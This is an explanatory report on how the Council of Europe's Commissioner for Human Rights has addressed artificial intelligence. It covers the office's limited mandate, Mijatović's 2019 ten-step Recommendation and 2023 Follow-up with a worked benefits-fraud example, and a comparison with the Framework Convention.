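# The Council of Europe Commissioners for Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence

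## What the Commissioner is and can do about AI

The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights is an independent official who advises 46 European states on human rights but cannot require them to follow the advice. The office dates from 1999. Five people have held it, according to Europe Watchdog's *The Council of Europe’s Commissioner for Human Rights*, and the last two have worked on artificial intelligence. Dunja Mijatović, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, served from 2018 to 2024. In May 2019 she issued a recommendation with ten steps for governments (the 2019 Recommendation), and in 2023 she reviewed what they had done about it (the 2023 Follow-up). Michael O'Flaherty, from Ireland, took office in April 2024 and has dealt with AI mainly through consultations, speeches and short public statements.

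### The Council of Europe and its institutions

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is separate from the European Union. It upholds the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that requires all Council members to protect basic rights. All 27 EU states are members, as are 19 others, including the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine. Russia was a member until 2022, when the Council expelled it over the war in Ukraine.

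The practical difference for AI is that the EU can legislate directly, while the Council of Europe must work through treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, binds companies and public bodies across the EU, bans a few uses of AI and puts the heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. National and EU authorities enforce it. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the Framework Convention, opened for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe may also join it. The Commissioner does not enforce the AI Act or the Convention.

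The Commissioner works alongside three larger Council of Europe institutions. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the foreign ministers of the 46 member states or their deputies, takes the organisation's decisions and supervises how states carry out the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The Parliamentary Assembly consists of members of national parliaments. The Court hears complaints against states and gives binding judgments. It decided 38,573 applications in 2025 and received 31,000 new ones, according to The Irish Times (2026). The Commissioner takes part in only a small fraction of the Court's cases and does not decide any of them.

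### The mandate and its limits

The Council of Europe (1999) set out the Commissioner's terms of reference in the twelve articles of Resolution (99) 50, which the Committee of Ministers adopted in Budapest on 7 May 1999. The resolution describes the office as a "non-judicial institution" that promotes education in, awareness of and respect for human rights. The Commissioner advises on how to prevent violations, points out shortcomings in the law and practice of member states, and helps states to remedy them, though only "with their agreement".

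The Assembly elects the Commissioner by a majority of votes from a list of three candidates, which the Committee of Ministers draws up from governments' nominations. The Commissioner serves a single, non-renewable six-year term and so does not have to seek re-election from the governments he or she criticises. Article 2 requires the Commissioner to be independent and impartial. Under Article 4, the Commissioner must take into account the views of the Committee and the Assembly on the office's activities, but is not bound by them. The Commissioner also submits an annual report to both bodies.

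Article 1 bars the office from taking up individual complaints. Someone who loses a disability benefit because of a faulty algorithm may write to the Commissioner, who can use the letter as evidence of a wider problem but cannot rule on the case. For a ruling, the person has to go to a national court or to one of the national human rights structures, a term that covers a country's human rights institution, equality body and ombudsman. These bodies are independent of the government, and many can investigate complaints. Under Articles 3(c) and 3(d), the Commissioner is to work with them and encourage states to set them up where they are missing, which helps to explain why both Commissioners mention them in almost everything they have written about AI.

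The Commissioner cannot give binding orders. No article says this explicitly, but Article 8 allows "recommendations, opinions and reports", and the resolution has no provision for orders, fines or sanctions. Under Article 6, states must help the Commissioner to travel and make contacts, and must provide "in good time" the information that the office requests. The private companies that build most AI systems have no duties to the Commissioner under the resolution, so the office has to reach them through governments or publicity.

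Candidates need recognised expertise in human rights but not in technology. Both Commissioners had nonetheless done related work before taking office. Mijatović was a communications regulator in Bosnia and Herzegovina, then media freedom representative of the 57-member Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe from 2010 to 2017. In that post she argued with governments about internet blocking and online censorship. O'Flaherty ran the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights from 2015 to 2023, while its researchers were studying how algorithms discriminate. Mijatović cited one of the agency's studies in her first statement on AI, when he was its director.

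### The tools, and which of them have served for AI

On AI, the two Commissioners have relied mostly on tools that are addressed to everyone and require no response. A recommendation is the most formal of these. The office's press release for the Council of Europe's *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019) described the ten steps as measures that national authorities can take, and no government had to respond. Article 5 of the resolution also rules out any general reporting system for member states, so Mijatović could not require 46 governments to report regularly on the ten steps. She could ask for information and compile it herself.

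A Human Rights Comment is even less formal. It is a short essay that the Commissioner signs and publishes online for governments and general readers, and no reply is expected. Mijatović began her work on AI with one in July 2018.

Country visits put more pressure on a particular government. According to the Council of Europe, the Commissioner meets ministers, members of parliament, judges and civil society groups, goes to places such as prisons and psychiatric hospitals, and may then send the authorities a report or letter with recommendations. Governments can comment in writing, and the office publishes the comments.

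AI has come up on such visits, but as a side issue. Mijatović's visit to Estonia in June 2018 focused on gender equality, the rights of older people and national human rights structures. Non-governmental organisations told her that, in a reform of support for people with reduced capacity to work, software had automatically re-evaluated each claimant's level of incapacity. The data in the national e-health platform were reportedly incomplete and few officials interviewed claimants in person, so some people with disabilities, including older people, lost benefits. Her *Report of the Commissioner for Human Rights of the Council of Europe* (2018) urged the authorities to investigate the errors and prevent them from recurring. It also suggested guidelines on the use of robots and AI in long-term care, where monitoring machines might intrude on privacy or restrict the movement of people with dementia.

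This single request to one government about one system is about as concrete as the office's work on AI gets. The evidence was thin, however. Mijatović was relaying what the organisations had told her, with no count of the people affected and no independent check of the software. Given that evidence, she was right to ask for an inquiry, which the Commissioner had no means of conducting.

The visit also showed that a well-equipped national body can do things the Commissioner cannot. Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, an independent official whom parliament elects for seven years, received 4,314 complaints in 2016–2017 and opened a case on around 30% of them. The Chancellor can also refer laws to the Supreme Court. The country's equality commissioner was short of money, and Mijatović asked the government to fund the post properly. In January 2026, O'Flaherty found a larger gap in Italy, one of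 the few member states with no national human rights institution, and urged it to create one with power to oversee human rights issues, including AI (O'Flaherty, 2026, *1st Periodic Activity Report 2026*).

Letters are the Commissioner's tool most likely to get a reply. The Commissioner writes to a named minister, prime minister or speaker of parliament, publishes the letter and posts any reply beside it. The resolution does not require governments to reply on the substance, but they often do. The British Home Secretary answered a letter about the policing of protests in late 2025, and Armenia's prime minister answered one about anti-discrimination law in spring 2026.

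AI is missing from this correspondence, at least recently. O'Flaherty's (2026) *3rd Periodic Activity Report 2025* summarises his letters from September to December 2025, none of which was devoted to AI. No letter from the first four months of 2026 was either. The Council of Europe's headlines from 10 July to 3 December 2026 announce letters on care homes, migrant return centres, protests and LGBTI organisations, but none on AI. The omission matters because a letter would make a government defend a specific system in public.

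The Commissioner can also intervene in cases before the Court, by sending written comments or speaking at the hearing. This required the Court's invitation until Protocol No. 14 to the Convention came into force on 1 June 2010. The judges consider the comments but are free to disagree. The Council of Europe's *Third party interventions* has forty entries from 2007 to February 2026, on matters such as asylum, jailed journalists and the recognition of same-sex couples, and none of them concerns AI. Another intervention, in September 2026, was about Georgia's law on foreign agents. The closest to the subject of AI is Mijatović's intervention of November 2019 over Türkiye's blocking of Wikipedia.

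Novelty cannot be the whole explanation, since Mijatović intervened in 2021 in a case about climate change, which was not a traditional subject for the Court either. A shortage of suitable cases may be part of the explanation, but at least one suitable case, *Glukhin v. Russia*, is missing from the Commissioner's list. In that case, the Court found in July 2023 that Russia had violated the rights to private life and free expression of a peaceful protester whom the Moscow police had tracked down with facial recognition.

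In expert consultations, the Commissioner collects advice as well as giving it. Mijatović held an exchange of views on AI in Amsterdam, which Slovenia's ombudsman, Peter Svetina, attended. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman in Amsterdam with the Human Rights Commissioner Dunja Mijatović* reports that he valued it because he thought most of the attention to AI went to economic growth and much less to fundamental rights. O'Flaherty consulted civil society organisations in November 2025 and published his conclusions on generative AI in March 2026 as "Chair's Notes". Such notes are public, and no government has to respond to them.

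The last tool is the short public statement, which O'Flaherty uses constantly. It may be a speech, a social media post or a "Shout Out", his name for a brief opinion piece on the office's website. He has written Shout Outs on social media bans for children and on AI in warfare, and in October 2026 he spoke in Warsaw on AI and justice. He can produce these statements quickly and respond to the news. But unless he includes a specific demand, they contain no request that anyone could later check.

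### Mijatović's first statements on AI

The Council of Europe published Mijatović's Human Rights Comment on AI, *Safeguarding human rights in the era of artificial intelligence*, on 3 July 2018, about three months after she took office. openDemocracy published a companion article, *In the era of artificial intelligence*, the same day. Mijatović wrote that AI touched many parts of her mandate. She traced most of the harm to authorities and companies making decisions with systems whose design and workings outsiders could not examine, and which might change over time without any safeguard.

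She first discussed privacy. Apps and social media platforms collect data on people's health, politics and family life, often without their knowledge, and use it to profile them and predict what they will do. She then turned to equality, arguing that a system that learns from biased human decisions will repeat the bias and make it look objective, and therefore harder to challenge. She cited research in which Google showed adverts for highly paid jobs more often to men than to women. She also mentioned software that had wrongly cut people off from healthcare and disability benefits, but did not name the system or the country, and she noted experts' doubts about programs that predict crime and reoffending.

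Mijatović's media background shows in the part on free expression. Facebook and YouTube were automatically filtering out violent extremist videos. She welcomed the aim, but the companies had not disclosed how they decided which videos were clearly illegal, so nobody could tell whether they were also removing lawful speech. She had a similar worry about filters that check uploads for copyright infringement. She was blunter about facial recognition, warning that a tool for finding terrorism suspects could also let governments watch everyone permanently, with consequences for freedom of assembly and of the press.

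Her recommendations built on existing law, chiefly the Court's judgments on private life and surveillance and the Council of Europe's data protection convention, which the organisation had modernised that year. She said states should ensure that companies respect human rights standards, demand more transparency about algorithms, teach the public how AI works and equip national human rights structures to handle new kinds of discrimination. She ended by calling for strict regulation but did not say what new rules she wanted.

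Mijatović was more specific on 26 February 2019 in Helsinki, at a conference that Finland, then chairing the Committee of Ministers, organised with the Council of Europe. In her speech, *We need to act now and put human rights at the centre*, she said she could take a state to court for harming her, but "I cannot sue an algorithm for harming me." A person can often sue the authority or company that used the algorithm, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds if taken literally. The real obstacle is proof. Mijatović also said that without information on how a system operates, it is difficult to correct its design or establish who is accountable.

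Mijatović's new example was Parcoursup, a national platform introduced in France in 2018 to handle applications to higher education. Applicants from certain secondary schools had complained of discrimination to the Defender of Rights, France's ombudsman. In two decisions in January 2019, the Defender identified place of residence and school of origin as potentially discriminatory criteria and recommended that the minister publish all information on how applications were assessed, including by algorithm. The Defender had not established that the algorithm discriminated, but the case supports her argument in a narrower way, by showing that an ombudsman with the power to take complaints could press for disclosure that applicants could not obtain on their own.

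In Helsinki, Mijatović also added older people and the economically disadvantaged to the groups she saw as most at risk, having heard reports through her Estonian visit that these groups were losing out. In 2018 she had named women, ethnic minorities, people with disabilities and LGBTI people. She also asked governments for measures that were not in the Comment, chiefly to push technology companies to assess how their systems affect human rights and to strengthen independent oversight. She said that "injecting ethics" into AI was not enough, at a time when voluntary ethical principles were the usual response to public worry about AI. She promised a document in the coming months to help member states, and the 2019 Recommendation followed on 14 May.

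## The ten steps of the 2019 Recommendation

In the 2019 Recommendation, Mijatović turned the concerns in her earlier statements into instructions for governments. It is 29 pages long and includes a checklist of what to do and avoid under each of its ten steps. Two human rights lawyers, Nani Jansen Reventlow and Jonathan McCully, helped her with both the Recommendation and the 2023 Follow-up. Jansen Reventlow was affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which lists her contribution to the Recommendation.

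### Whom it addresses and what it counts as AI

Mijatović addressed the ten steps to the 47 member states at the time, although the principles concern anyone who significantly influences how an AI system is developed or used. Governments have to pass the requirements on to companies through their own laws and contracts.

Mijatović built on rights that states had already accepted, above all those in the Convention, and on earlier Council of Europe texts about AI in courts, data protection and manipulation by algorithms. The Council of Europe later recalled that an expert study for the organisation had concluded in December 2017 that the growing use of algorithmic systems could affect every human right. Another of her sources was a 2018 report by David Kaye, the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression. According to Digital Watch's *UN Special Rapporteur explores AI implications for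 human rights*, Kaye also covered privacy, discrimination and the right to a remedy. Her main addition was a procedure setting out who should check a system, when, and what should happen if the check finds problems.

The Commissioner defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes recommendations, predictions or decisions for a given set of objectives. Her wording closely resembles a 2018 definition by experts at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* gives the example of a credit-scoring system, which combines data on borrowers with rules written by people to produce a score for approving or refusing a loan. The definition is based on the kind of output, so it covers a simple formula for ranking benefit claimants as well as a large neural network.

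In 2023 the OECD added "content" to the outputs listed in its definition of an AI system, but the 2019 Recommendation's definition does not include it. A chatbot that writes letters or summaries therefore meets the 2019 definition only if its text amounts to a recommendation, a prediction or a decision.

### The human rights impact assessment

The first step, the human rights impact assessment, is the most detailed. It is a structured check, before and during use, of how a system may affect people's rights. Mijatović wanted each country to have a law requiring public authorities to do them. Companies had carried out such assessments for years, for example at a mine in Eritrea, but had little experience of applying them to AI, according to Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*.

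The authority's first step is to assess the system. It must do so before buying or developing one, and it must also assess those it already has. It considers the system's purpose, scope and setting, as well as how officials use it, because they may influence the input data and may read too much into the results.

An independent oversight body, or an outside researcher or auditor with the right expertise, then reviews the system. Mijatović suggested involving national human rights structures. The review is external because an authority that wants a system has a motive to judge it favourably.

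If either check reveals a real risk to human rights, the authority has to set out safeguards that would prevent or reduce it. If the system is already in use, the authority must suspend it immediately until the safeguards are in place. No public authority should use a system if no safeguard can meaningfully reduce the risk. The authority also has to remedy any violation that an assessment uncovers and keep it from happening again.

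The authority must publish the findings and repeat the assessment at each new phase of the system's life. A tool that was acceptable when a city tested it on old files may not be acceptable once it affects people's payments.

A public body cannot carry out the assessment properly if the supplier refuses to explain its product. Mijatović therefore told public bodies not to buy from companies that will not waive trade secrets or confidentiality clauses that get in the way of the assessment or its publication. This is her strongest means of influencing companies, since an authority that cannot order a supplier to disclose information can still buy from another. It is weaker where there are no alternative suppliers. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020) acknowledged this difficulty a year later, warning that a lack of choice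 in computing infrastructure may hamper states in meeting their human rights obligations.

### The other nine steps

For private companies, Mijatović relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding framework from 2011. She recommended that governments tell everyone who develops or uses AI that they are expected to "know and show" that they respect human rights. Companies do this through due diligence, which means continually looking for harm their products might do, acting on what they find and reporting on it openly. She did not give companies a fixed sequence of checks or a rule on when to withdraw a product.

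On transparency, Mijatović recommended that people be able to find out when an AI system played a part in a decision that meaningfully affected their rights, and to understand how the authority reached and verified that decision. Anyone who deals with an AI system in a public service, such as welfare or healthcare, should know it and be able to reach a human professional without delay. To make the system as a whole transparent, the authority can either publish enough information for outsiders to judge it or submit to a thorough independent audit. She also ruled out any system too complex for humans to review and scrutinise.

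The next step is independent oversight. States should pass laws that task independent bodies with supervising both public authorities and companies. These bodies should investigate on their own initiative, handle complaints, periodically reassess what AI systems can do, and intervene where they find a risk of violations. The Commissioner lacks most of these powers. O'Flaherty later divided oversight into seven elements.

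In the step on equality, Mijatović asked for the highest level of scrutiny of AI in law enforcement, particularly of programs that predict where crime will happen or who will commit it. An independent auditor should test such a program before the police use it. If the audit finds discriminatory effects that point to profiling of a particular group, the police must not use the program. She dealt with facial recognition separately, as a threat to freedom of assembly, and asked states to regulate it strictly.

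Her rules on remedies address the complaint she had made in Helsinki, that nobody can sue an algorithm. AI systems must remain under human control, and responsibility for a violation must always lie with a natural or legal person (a human being or an organisation such as a ministry or a company). An authority cannot escape responsibility on the grounds that no official ordered the harmful act. People should at least be able to have a human intervene in an automated decision that significantly affects them.

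Mijatović also recommended that claimants have access to relevant evidence held by the other side, including, where it matters, the system's training data and details of how officials acted on its results. Courts and other authorities should be sceptical of what she called the "allure of objectivity", the impression that a number from a computer is neutral and therefore correct. They should not demand stronger evidence from the person who challenges a decision than from the body that made it.

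Under the remaining steps, governments should consult the public at least when they buy an AI system and when they assess it, and publish the key facts about the system for these consultations. They should give extra protection to sensitive data, including biometric data such as face scans. They should prevent technology monopolies that could restrict the flow of information, and track the jobs that AI creates and destroys. They should also teach officials, judges, police officers and the general public how AI works and how it can affect people's rights.

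### A worked example

An invented case shows how the steps fit together. A city pays benefits to 100,000 people, 2% of whom commit fraud. It wants to buy a system that scores every recipient and flags suspicious ones. The system flags 90% of the people who commit fraud and 5% of those who do not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit fraud | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Do not commit fraud | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
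| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

The supplier could truthfully advertise the system as about 95% accurate, since it classifies 94,900 of the 100,000 people correctly. But 4,900 of the 6,700 people it flags, about 73%, are innocent. Honest recipients outnumber fraudsters 49 to one, so even a small error rate among honest recipients produces more wrong flags than there are fraudsters. The Committee of Ministers had this effect in mind in 2020, when it noted that the number of errors grows with the number of people a system covers (Council of Europe).

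A flag still raises the probability that a recipient has committed fraud from 2% to about 27%, which is a reasonable ground for reviewing the file but a very poor one for stopping a payment.

The city has to work this out before it signs the contract. Its self-assessment would consider what happens to a family whose money stops for two months by mistake, and whether officials with 6,700 files would really check each one. The outside reviewer might then compare groups. Suppose that 12,250 of the honest recipients were born abroad, and that the system flags 12% of them but only 4% of the other 85,750. That makes 1,470 wrong flags in the first group and 3,430 in the second, the same 4,900 in total. The overall error rate of 5% would not show that honest recipients born abroad are three times as likely to be flagged as other honest recipients. If the supplier refused to let the reviewer run this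 comparison, the city should not buy the system.

The city then needs safeguards against this risk. It could raise the score at which the system flags someone. If the system then flagged 70% of the people who commit fraud and 1% of the rest, wrong flags would fall from 4,900 to 980, but missed cases of fraud would rise from 200 to 600. Mijatović gave no formula for choosing between the two settings. Under her procedure, the city must choose openly and explain its choice, and in the 2023 Follow-up she asked authorities to state how many false positives and false negatives they expect. Neither setting removes the difference between the groups. The city would also have to correct that difference or, if it could not, abandon the system.

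Suppose the city goes ahead with the system and it flags a woman who has done nothing wrong. She should receive a notice saying, in words she can understand, that an AI system contributed to the suspicion. She should also have a quick way to reach an official, who should look at her actual circumstances and hear her side before deciding anything. If officials merely confirm the scores, the 73% of flags that are wrong will become wrong decisions.

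If she loses her benefit anyway, she can complain to an oversight body or go to court. The city is responsible, even if the mistake is in the supplier's software. It has to hand over the information she needs, such as the data behind her score and how the official used it. A judge wary of the "allure of objectivity" would ask how often flags turn out to be wrong, rather than expect her to prove her innocence against a figure of 95%.

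### Where the text is weakest

A city that ignored the ten steps would face no penalty under the Recommendation, because the Commissioner's office cannot impose any. This is a serious objection, since authorities with a lot to hide have little reason to cooperate. The best reply is that the Commissioner asked for laws, which could carry penalties, and that the rights behind the steps already bind states. The woman in the example can rely on the Convention whether or not her government follows the Recommendation.

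Non-binding standards can also become law, and the EU did eventually legislate for something similar. Article 27 of the AI Act obliges some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before use, though *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) stresses how narrow its scope is. Mantelero credits the European Parliament with getting the duty into the Act and traces it to the broader international practice of impact assessment. Article 27 therefore shows that a state can make such checks compulsory, but not that the Recommendation caused the EU to do so.

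The second weakness is that public bodies have stricter duties than companies. A city has to assess, publish and suspend, while a bank that scores its customers or an employer that filters job applications by algorithm has to exercise due diligence, which leaves much more to its own judgement. The difference can be defended on legal grounds, because states are parties to the Convention and companies are not. Some campaigners wanted to keep it. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* insists on separating states' assessments from companies' due diligence. Mijatović did, however, want oversight bodies and remedies to cover private companies too.

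This defence is only partly convincing. A rejected job applicant may be hurt as badly as a benefit claimant, and the employer does not need a public contract, so the ban on buying from secretive suppliers does not affect it. The Committee of Ministers narrowed the gap in 2020 with a separate, also non-binding, set of responsibilities for companies of every size, including regular testing and documented efforts to respect human rights.

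The rule against systems too complex for human scrutiny is the hardest to apply today. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text and contain no list of rules for an inspector to read. Even their makers cannot fully explain them. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, long hoped to understand its models' mechanisms completely, but its research team has moved towards work that benefits safety sooner. One reason is a worry that a model's answers and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

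The rule is more workable if scrutiny means that humans can test the system and check its results. If it means a complete account of how a system works inside, public bodies cannot use any large language model. An auditor can give a model thousands of benefit claims, change only the claimant's name or country of birth, and see whether the answers change. Mijatović's text supports the more workable reading because it allows an independent audit as an alternative to public disclosure. The Committee of Ministers set a similar limit in 2020, telling states to refuse systems whose opacity makes human control and oversight impractical.

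This reply works better for the system as a whole than for the individual. An audit can show that a model treats two groups alike without explaining why it flagged a particular woman, and she is entitled to an explanation she can understand. The model can write her a fluent one, but nobody can be sure that it describes what produced the flag. On a fair reading, the Recommendation would let a city use a language model to sort its post or draft letters that staff check, but not to decide on benefits unless an official could justify each decision on independent grounds. Mijatović did not specify which uses are acceptable, and authorities that want to use these models need to know.

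### How civil society and lawyers received it

The first reactions were friendly. One came from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on the freedom to associate and protest and had taken part in the drafting. ECNL reported in *AI systems should respect freedom of assembly and association* (2019), published two days after the launch, that Mijatović had adopted all its proposals on civic space. It also praised the outside review and found the checklist easy to follow. This is good evidence that she listened to campaigners, but weaker evidence of the text's quality.

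In August 2019, the digital rights group Access Now and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, commented on the draft of what became the Committee of Ministers' 2020 recommendation. They urged the experts preparing it to borrow language from the Commissioner's Recommendation, and asked for an explicit reference to freedom of assembly, compulsory impact assessments for public authorities and independent outside review. The Committee's final text mentions freedom of assembly and calls for compulsory assessments of high-risk systems, with independent expert review. Its rule on suspending risky systems, or not using them at all, is almost the same as Mijatović's, though the resemblance alone doesn't show who influenced whom. The 2020 text carries more political weight because governments adopted it themselves.

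Reed Smith, a law firm that advises companies, expected the ten steps to inform future regulation. Its *Council Of Europe Publish Recommendations For The Regulation Of AI* (2019) called some of the targets ambitious and reminded clients that they created no obligation. Another law firm, Covington, made a similar point about the Committee of Ministers' draft. Its *AI update algorithmic systems and human rights* (2020) said that EU laws often build on Council of Europe standards. In the trade press, Biometric Update's *European Commissioner calls for strict regulation of facial recognition* led with facial recognition, a technology its readers sell.

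The most useful criticism came later and concerned impact assessments in general. ECNL itself had become more cautious by the time it wrote *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights* with the research institute Data & Society, about HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's own assessment method. The two organisations pointed out that there was no single agreed way to assess an AI system's effects on human rights, and that no assessment was likely to catch them all. An assessment also does not oblige anyone to change anything, and an organisation acting in bad faith can use one to justify a system it has already decided to buy. Mijatović had anticipated part of this with her rules on outside review, publication and suspension, but those rules protect people only where a national law makes them compulsory and someone enforces it.

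## What states and treaty-makers did with the recommendations

In the Council of Europe's 2023 Follow-up, *Human rights by design*, Mijatović concluded that governments had carried out parts of the 2019 Recommendation, but inconsistently and often too late.

Mijatović based the review on research and a large meeting in March 2023, where she exchanged views with 30 heads and senior representatives of national human rights structures. She quoted some of them, without names, throughout the text. They knew the problems well because many of them handle complaints, but they also had something to gain, since she recommended a larger role for bodies like theirs in nearly every area she reviewed. The Follow-up gives examples but does not count how many states had taken each step, so it is better evidence that a problem existed than of how common it was.

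### What Mijatović found

Mijatović's central criticism was that states had dealt with AI piecemeal, regulating one sector at a time and considering only a few rights, usually privacy and non-discrimination. They relied almost entirely on data protection law to control companies. Regulators can impose heavy fines under that law, but it does not cover systems that harm people without processing personal data. Data protection authorities also rarely have the expertise or the mandate to deal with other rights. Mijatović gave the example of a filter that wrongly removes someone's post. The removal restricts the person's free expression, and they may also miss out on a job if recruitment software later picks up the removal.

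Some governments had turned to ethics instead. France set up a pilot committee on digital ethics in 2019, and Finland had an AI ethics committee. Mijatović did not object to ethics as such, but states have legal duties under human rights law, and a committee that works only from ethical principles does not check whether they fulfil them. She cited a Swedish study from 2022, which found that public agencies knew AI could discriminate but did not systematically consider this when they analysed risks. (She credited the study to Sweden's Gender Equality Authority, but her link leads to the Equality Ombudsman.)

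Mijatović also found too little transparency. Trade secrets still kept information from courts, regulators and national human rights structures. In 2019 she had asked states to consult the public specifically on AI and human rights, and on whether to buy or use particular systems. She found no state that had done either, though Ireland had consulted the public on its AI strategy and Spain had held two rounds of consultation on a charter of digital rights.

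Her last finding was that governments had made little use of AI to strengthen rights. They had left the choice of what to build to companies, which build what sells. She suggested using AI to expose prejudice or to identify the people most in need of help. This is the least developed part of the Follow-up, because she described no system that had done either. Software that ranks people by need can also make the same kinds of mistake as software that ranks them by suspicion of fraud.

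### The new demands

Most of Mijatović's 2023 additions concern what happens after a system has harmed someone. She asked states to consider collective redress, which lets many people bring a claim together. This suits AI because one faulty system can harm thousands of people in the same way, while each person's loss may be too small to justify an individual lawsuit.

She also wanted new AI laws to reverse the burden of proof in discrimination complaints, as EU equality law already does. Once the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to show that there was none. In the invented city from the previous section, a woman born abroad could point out that the system wrongly flags 12% of honest recipients like her and only 4% of the others. The city would then have to justify the difference. The woman would need those figures first, so Mijatović asked for courts,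 regulators and national human rights structures to have the power to make AI companies and authorities disclose details of their systems. She thought these bodies needed access even to datasets and source code.

The most drastic demand was for powers to halt systems. Under the 2019 procedure, the authority that uses a risky system has to suspend it. In 2023 Mijatović wanted courts and independent bodies to be able to impose a moratorium, order the deletion of datasets, or have a system destroyed if it was created through unlawful data processing. Deleting the data is often not enough, because a trained model keeps the patterns it learned from them. She did not explain how serious a violation would have to be to justify destruction, or who would keep a public service running in the meantime.

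### The national examples, checked

Mijatović's most impressive example was the Netherlands, which she wrote had in 2022 become the first member state to require public institutions to carry out and publish human rights impact assessments before using algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. The official documents she linked to do not support this. They are a motion in the House of Representatives and a government guide to carrying out such assessments. A motion asks the government to act but is not a law, and nobody can go to court because an authority has ignored it. Article 27 of the AI Act is a firmer but narrow basis for requiring assessments, and its timetable became part of the dispute over simplifying EU rules.

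The Dutch algorithm register also began with a motion, in January 2021. The House wanted the public to see which algorithms the government used, for what purpose and on which data. The government opened a national register in December 2022, more than two years after Amsterdam and Helsinki had launched theirs. A register helps a journalist or an ombudsman find a system before anyone has complained about it, but only if the authority has entered it, and no general law required Dutch authorities to do so when the register opened.

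Mijatović wrote that Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Standard of November 2021 "obliges" the public sector to give more information about algorithms that support decisions on individuals, but it was a voluntary pilot at the time. Ministers made it compulsory for central government departments only in February 2024, through policy rather than statute.

Spain created the AI supervisory agency that Mijatović expected to start work in late 2023. The government approved its statute that August and chose A Coruña as its seat. The agency can supervise uses of AI that affect fundamental rights, but it belongs to the ministry in charge of digital policy. This arrangement is awkward because the ministry also promotes AI, and Mijatović had asked for full independence.

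Courts and regulators had meanwhile applied existing laws to AI. In England and Wales, appeal judges ruled in 2020 that the rules on police facial recognition gave officers too much discretion. The same year, a court in Bologna held that a food-delivery company's system for ranking riders discriminated indirectly, and criticised the company for not disclosing how it calculated the scores. Poland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled in 2021 that the public could request the algorithm that assigns cases to judges. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022 over its use of algorithms. Mijatović noted that claimants had waited years for a first decision, and took the small number of cases as a sign that most harm went unreported.

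In the best-known case, the District Court of The Hague in 2020 struck down the law behind SyRI, a system that combined data from several Dutch authorities to pick out people for fraud investigations. Mijatović wrote that SyRI's profiling had led to mistaken repayment demands that ruined families, but those demands were part of the childcare benefits scandal, a separate affair in which the tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The actual judgment is more useful to her argument. The court found a violation of the right to private life largely because outsiders could not check how SyRI worked, and the claimants did not have to prove that it had ruined anyone.

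### The Framework Convention compared with the ten steps

A committee began examining whether a treaty was feasible in 2019, and a successor committee began drafting the text in 2022, according to the Council of Europe's page on the treaty. The 46 member states negotiated with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Canada, while 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024.

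Mijatović published the Follow-up during these negotiations and used it to press both negotiators and governments. She pointed out that the draft left open whether states would have to set up supervisory authorities, and described the powers such authorities should have. She welcomed the presence of the European networks of human rights institutions and equality bodies as observers. She also told governments not to wait for the outcome, because they already had a duty to protect people from abuses by companies.

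The final treaty requires states to assess the impact of AI, but leaves out most of Mijatović's procedure. Under Article 16, they must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, both before an AI system is used and repeatedly afterwards. According to the treaty's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), a state may do this by sorting uses of AI into risk categories in its regulations, or by requiring assessments only for certain types of system. Publishing the harmful effects and giving independent auditors access are optional. Each state also decides which uses are incompatible with human rights, and whether to ban them or take a milder measure. The invented city could therefore buy its fraud software without an outside review or a published assessment, if national law allowed it.

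States can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary schemes. Each state has to declare its choice. Norway and the EU chose the first option, which the EU will carry out through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. A state that relies on voluntary measures may leave a rejected job applicant without the independent oversight or remedies that Mijatović wanted.

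The treaty differs most from the recommendations in how it handles national security. In the Follow-up, Mijatović asked for laws that cover every AI system capable of interfering with human rights, whatever the sector, and she named intrusive spyware as an example of states acting too slowly. States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, even when a private company carries them out, and the treaty excludes national defence altogether. It does cover ordinary police work when national security is not at stake.

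The Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the European Convention on Human Rights still applies in areas that the treaty leaves out, and to member states that never join the treaty. Someone under surveillance can therefore still complain to the Court in Strasbourg, but only after the event and only if they find out about the surveillance.

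Mijatović had asked for fully independent oversight authorities that could suspend a system. Negotiators accepted the principle of oversight but required less independence. Article 26 requires effective mechanisms with enough powers, expertise and resources, and states may use existing bodies. These bodies must act independently and impartially, but the Explanatory Report allows oversight units inside government bodies that themselves assess or supervise AI.

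A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will follow how states apply the treaty. It will not hear individual complaints, but each state must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. This reporting duty is a real gain over the ten steps, which did not require states to report.

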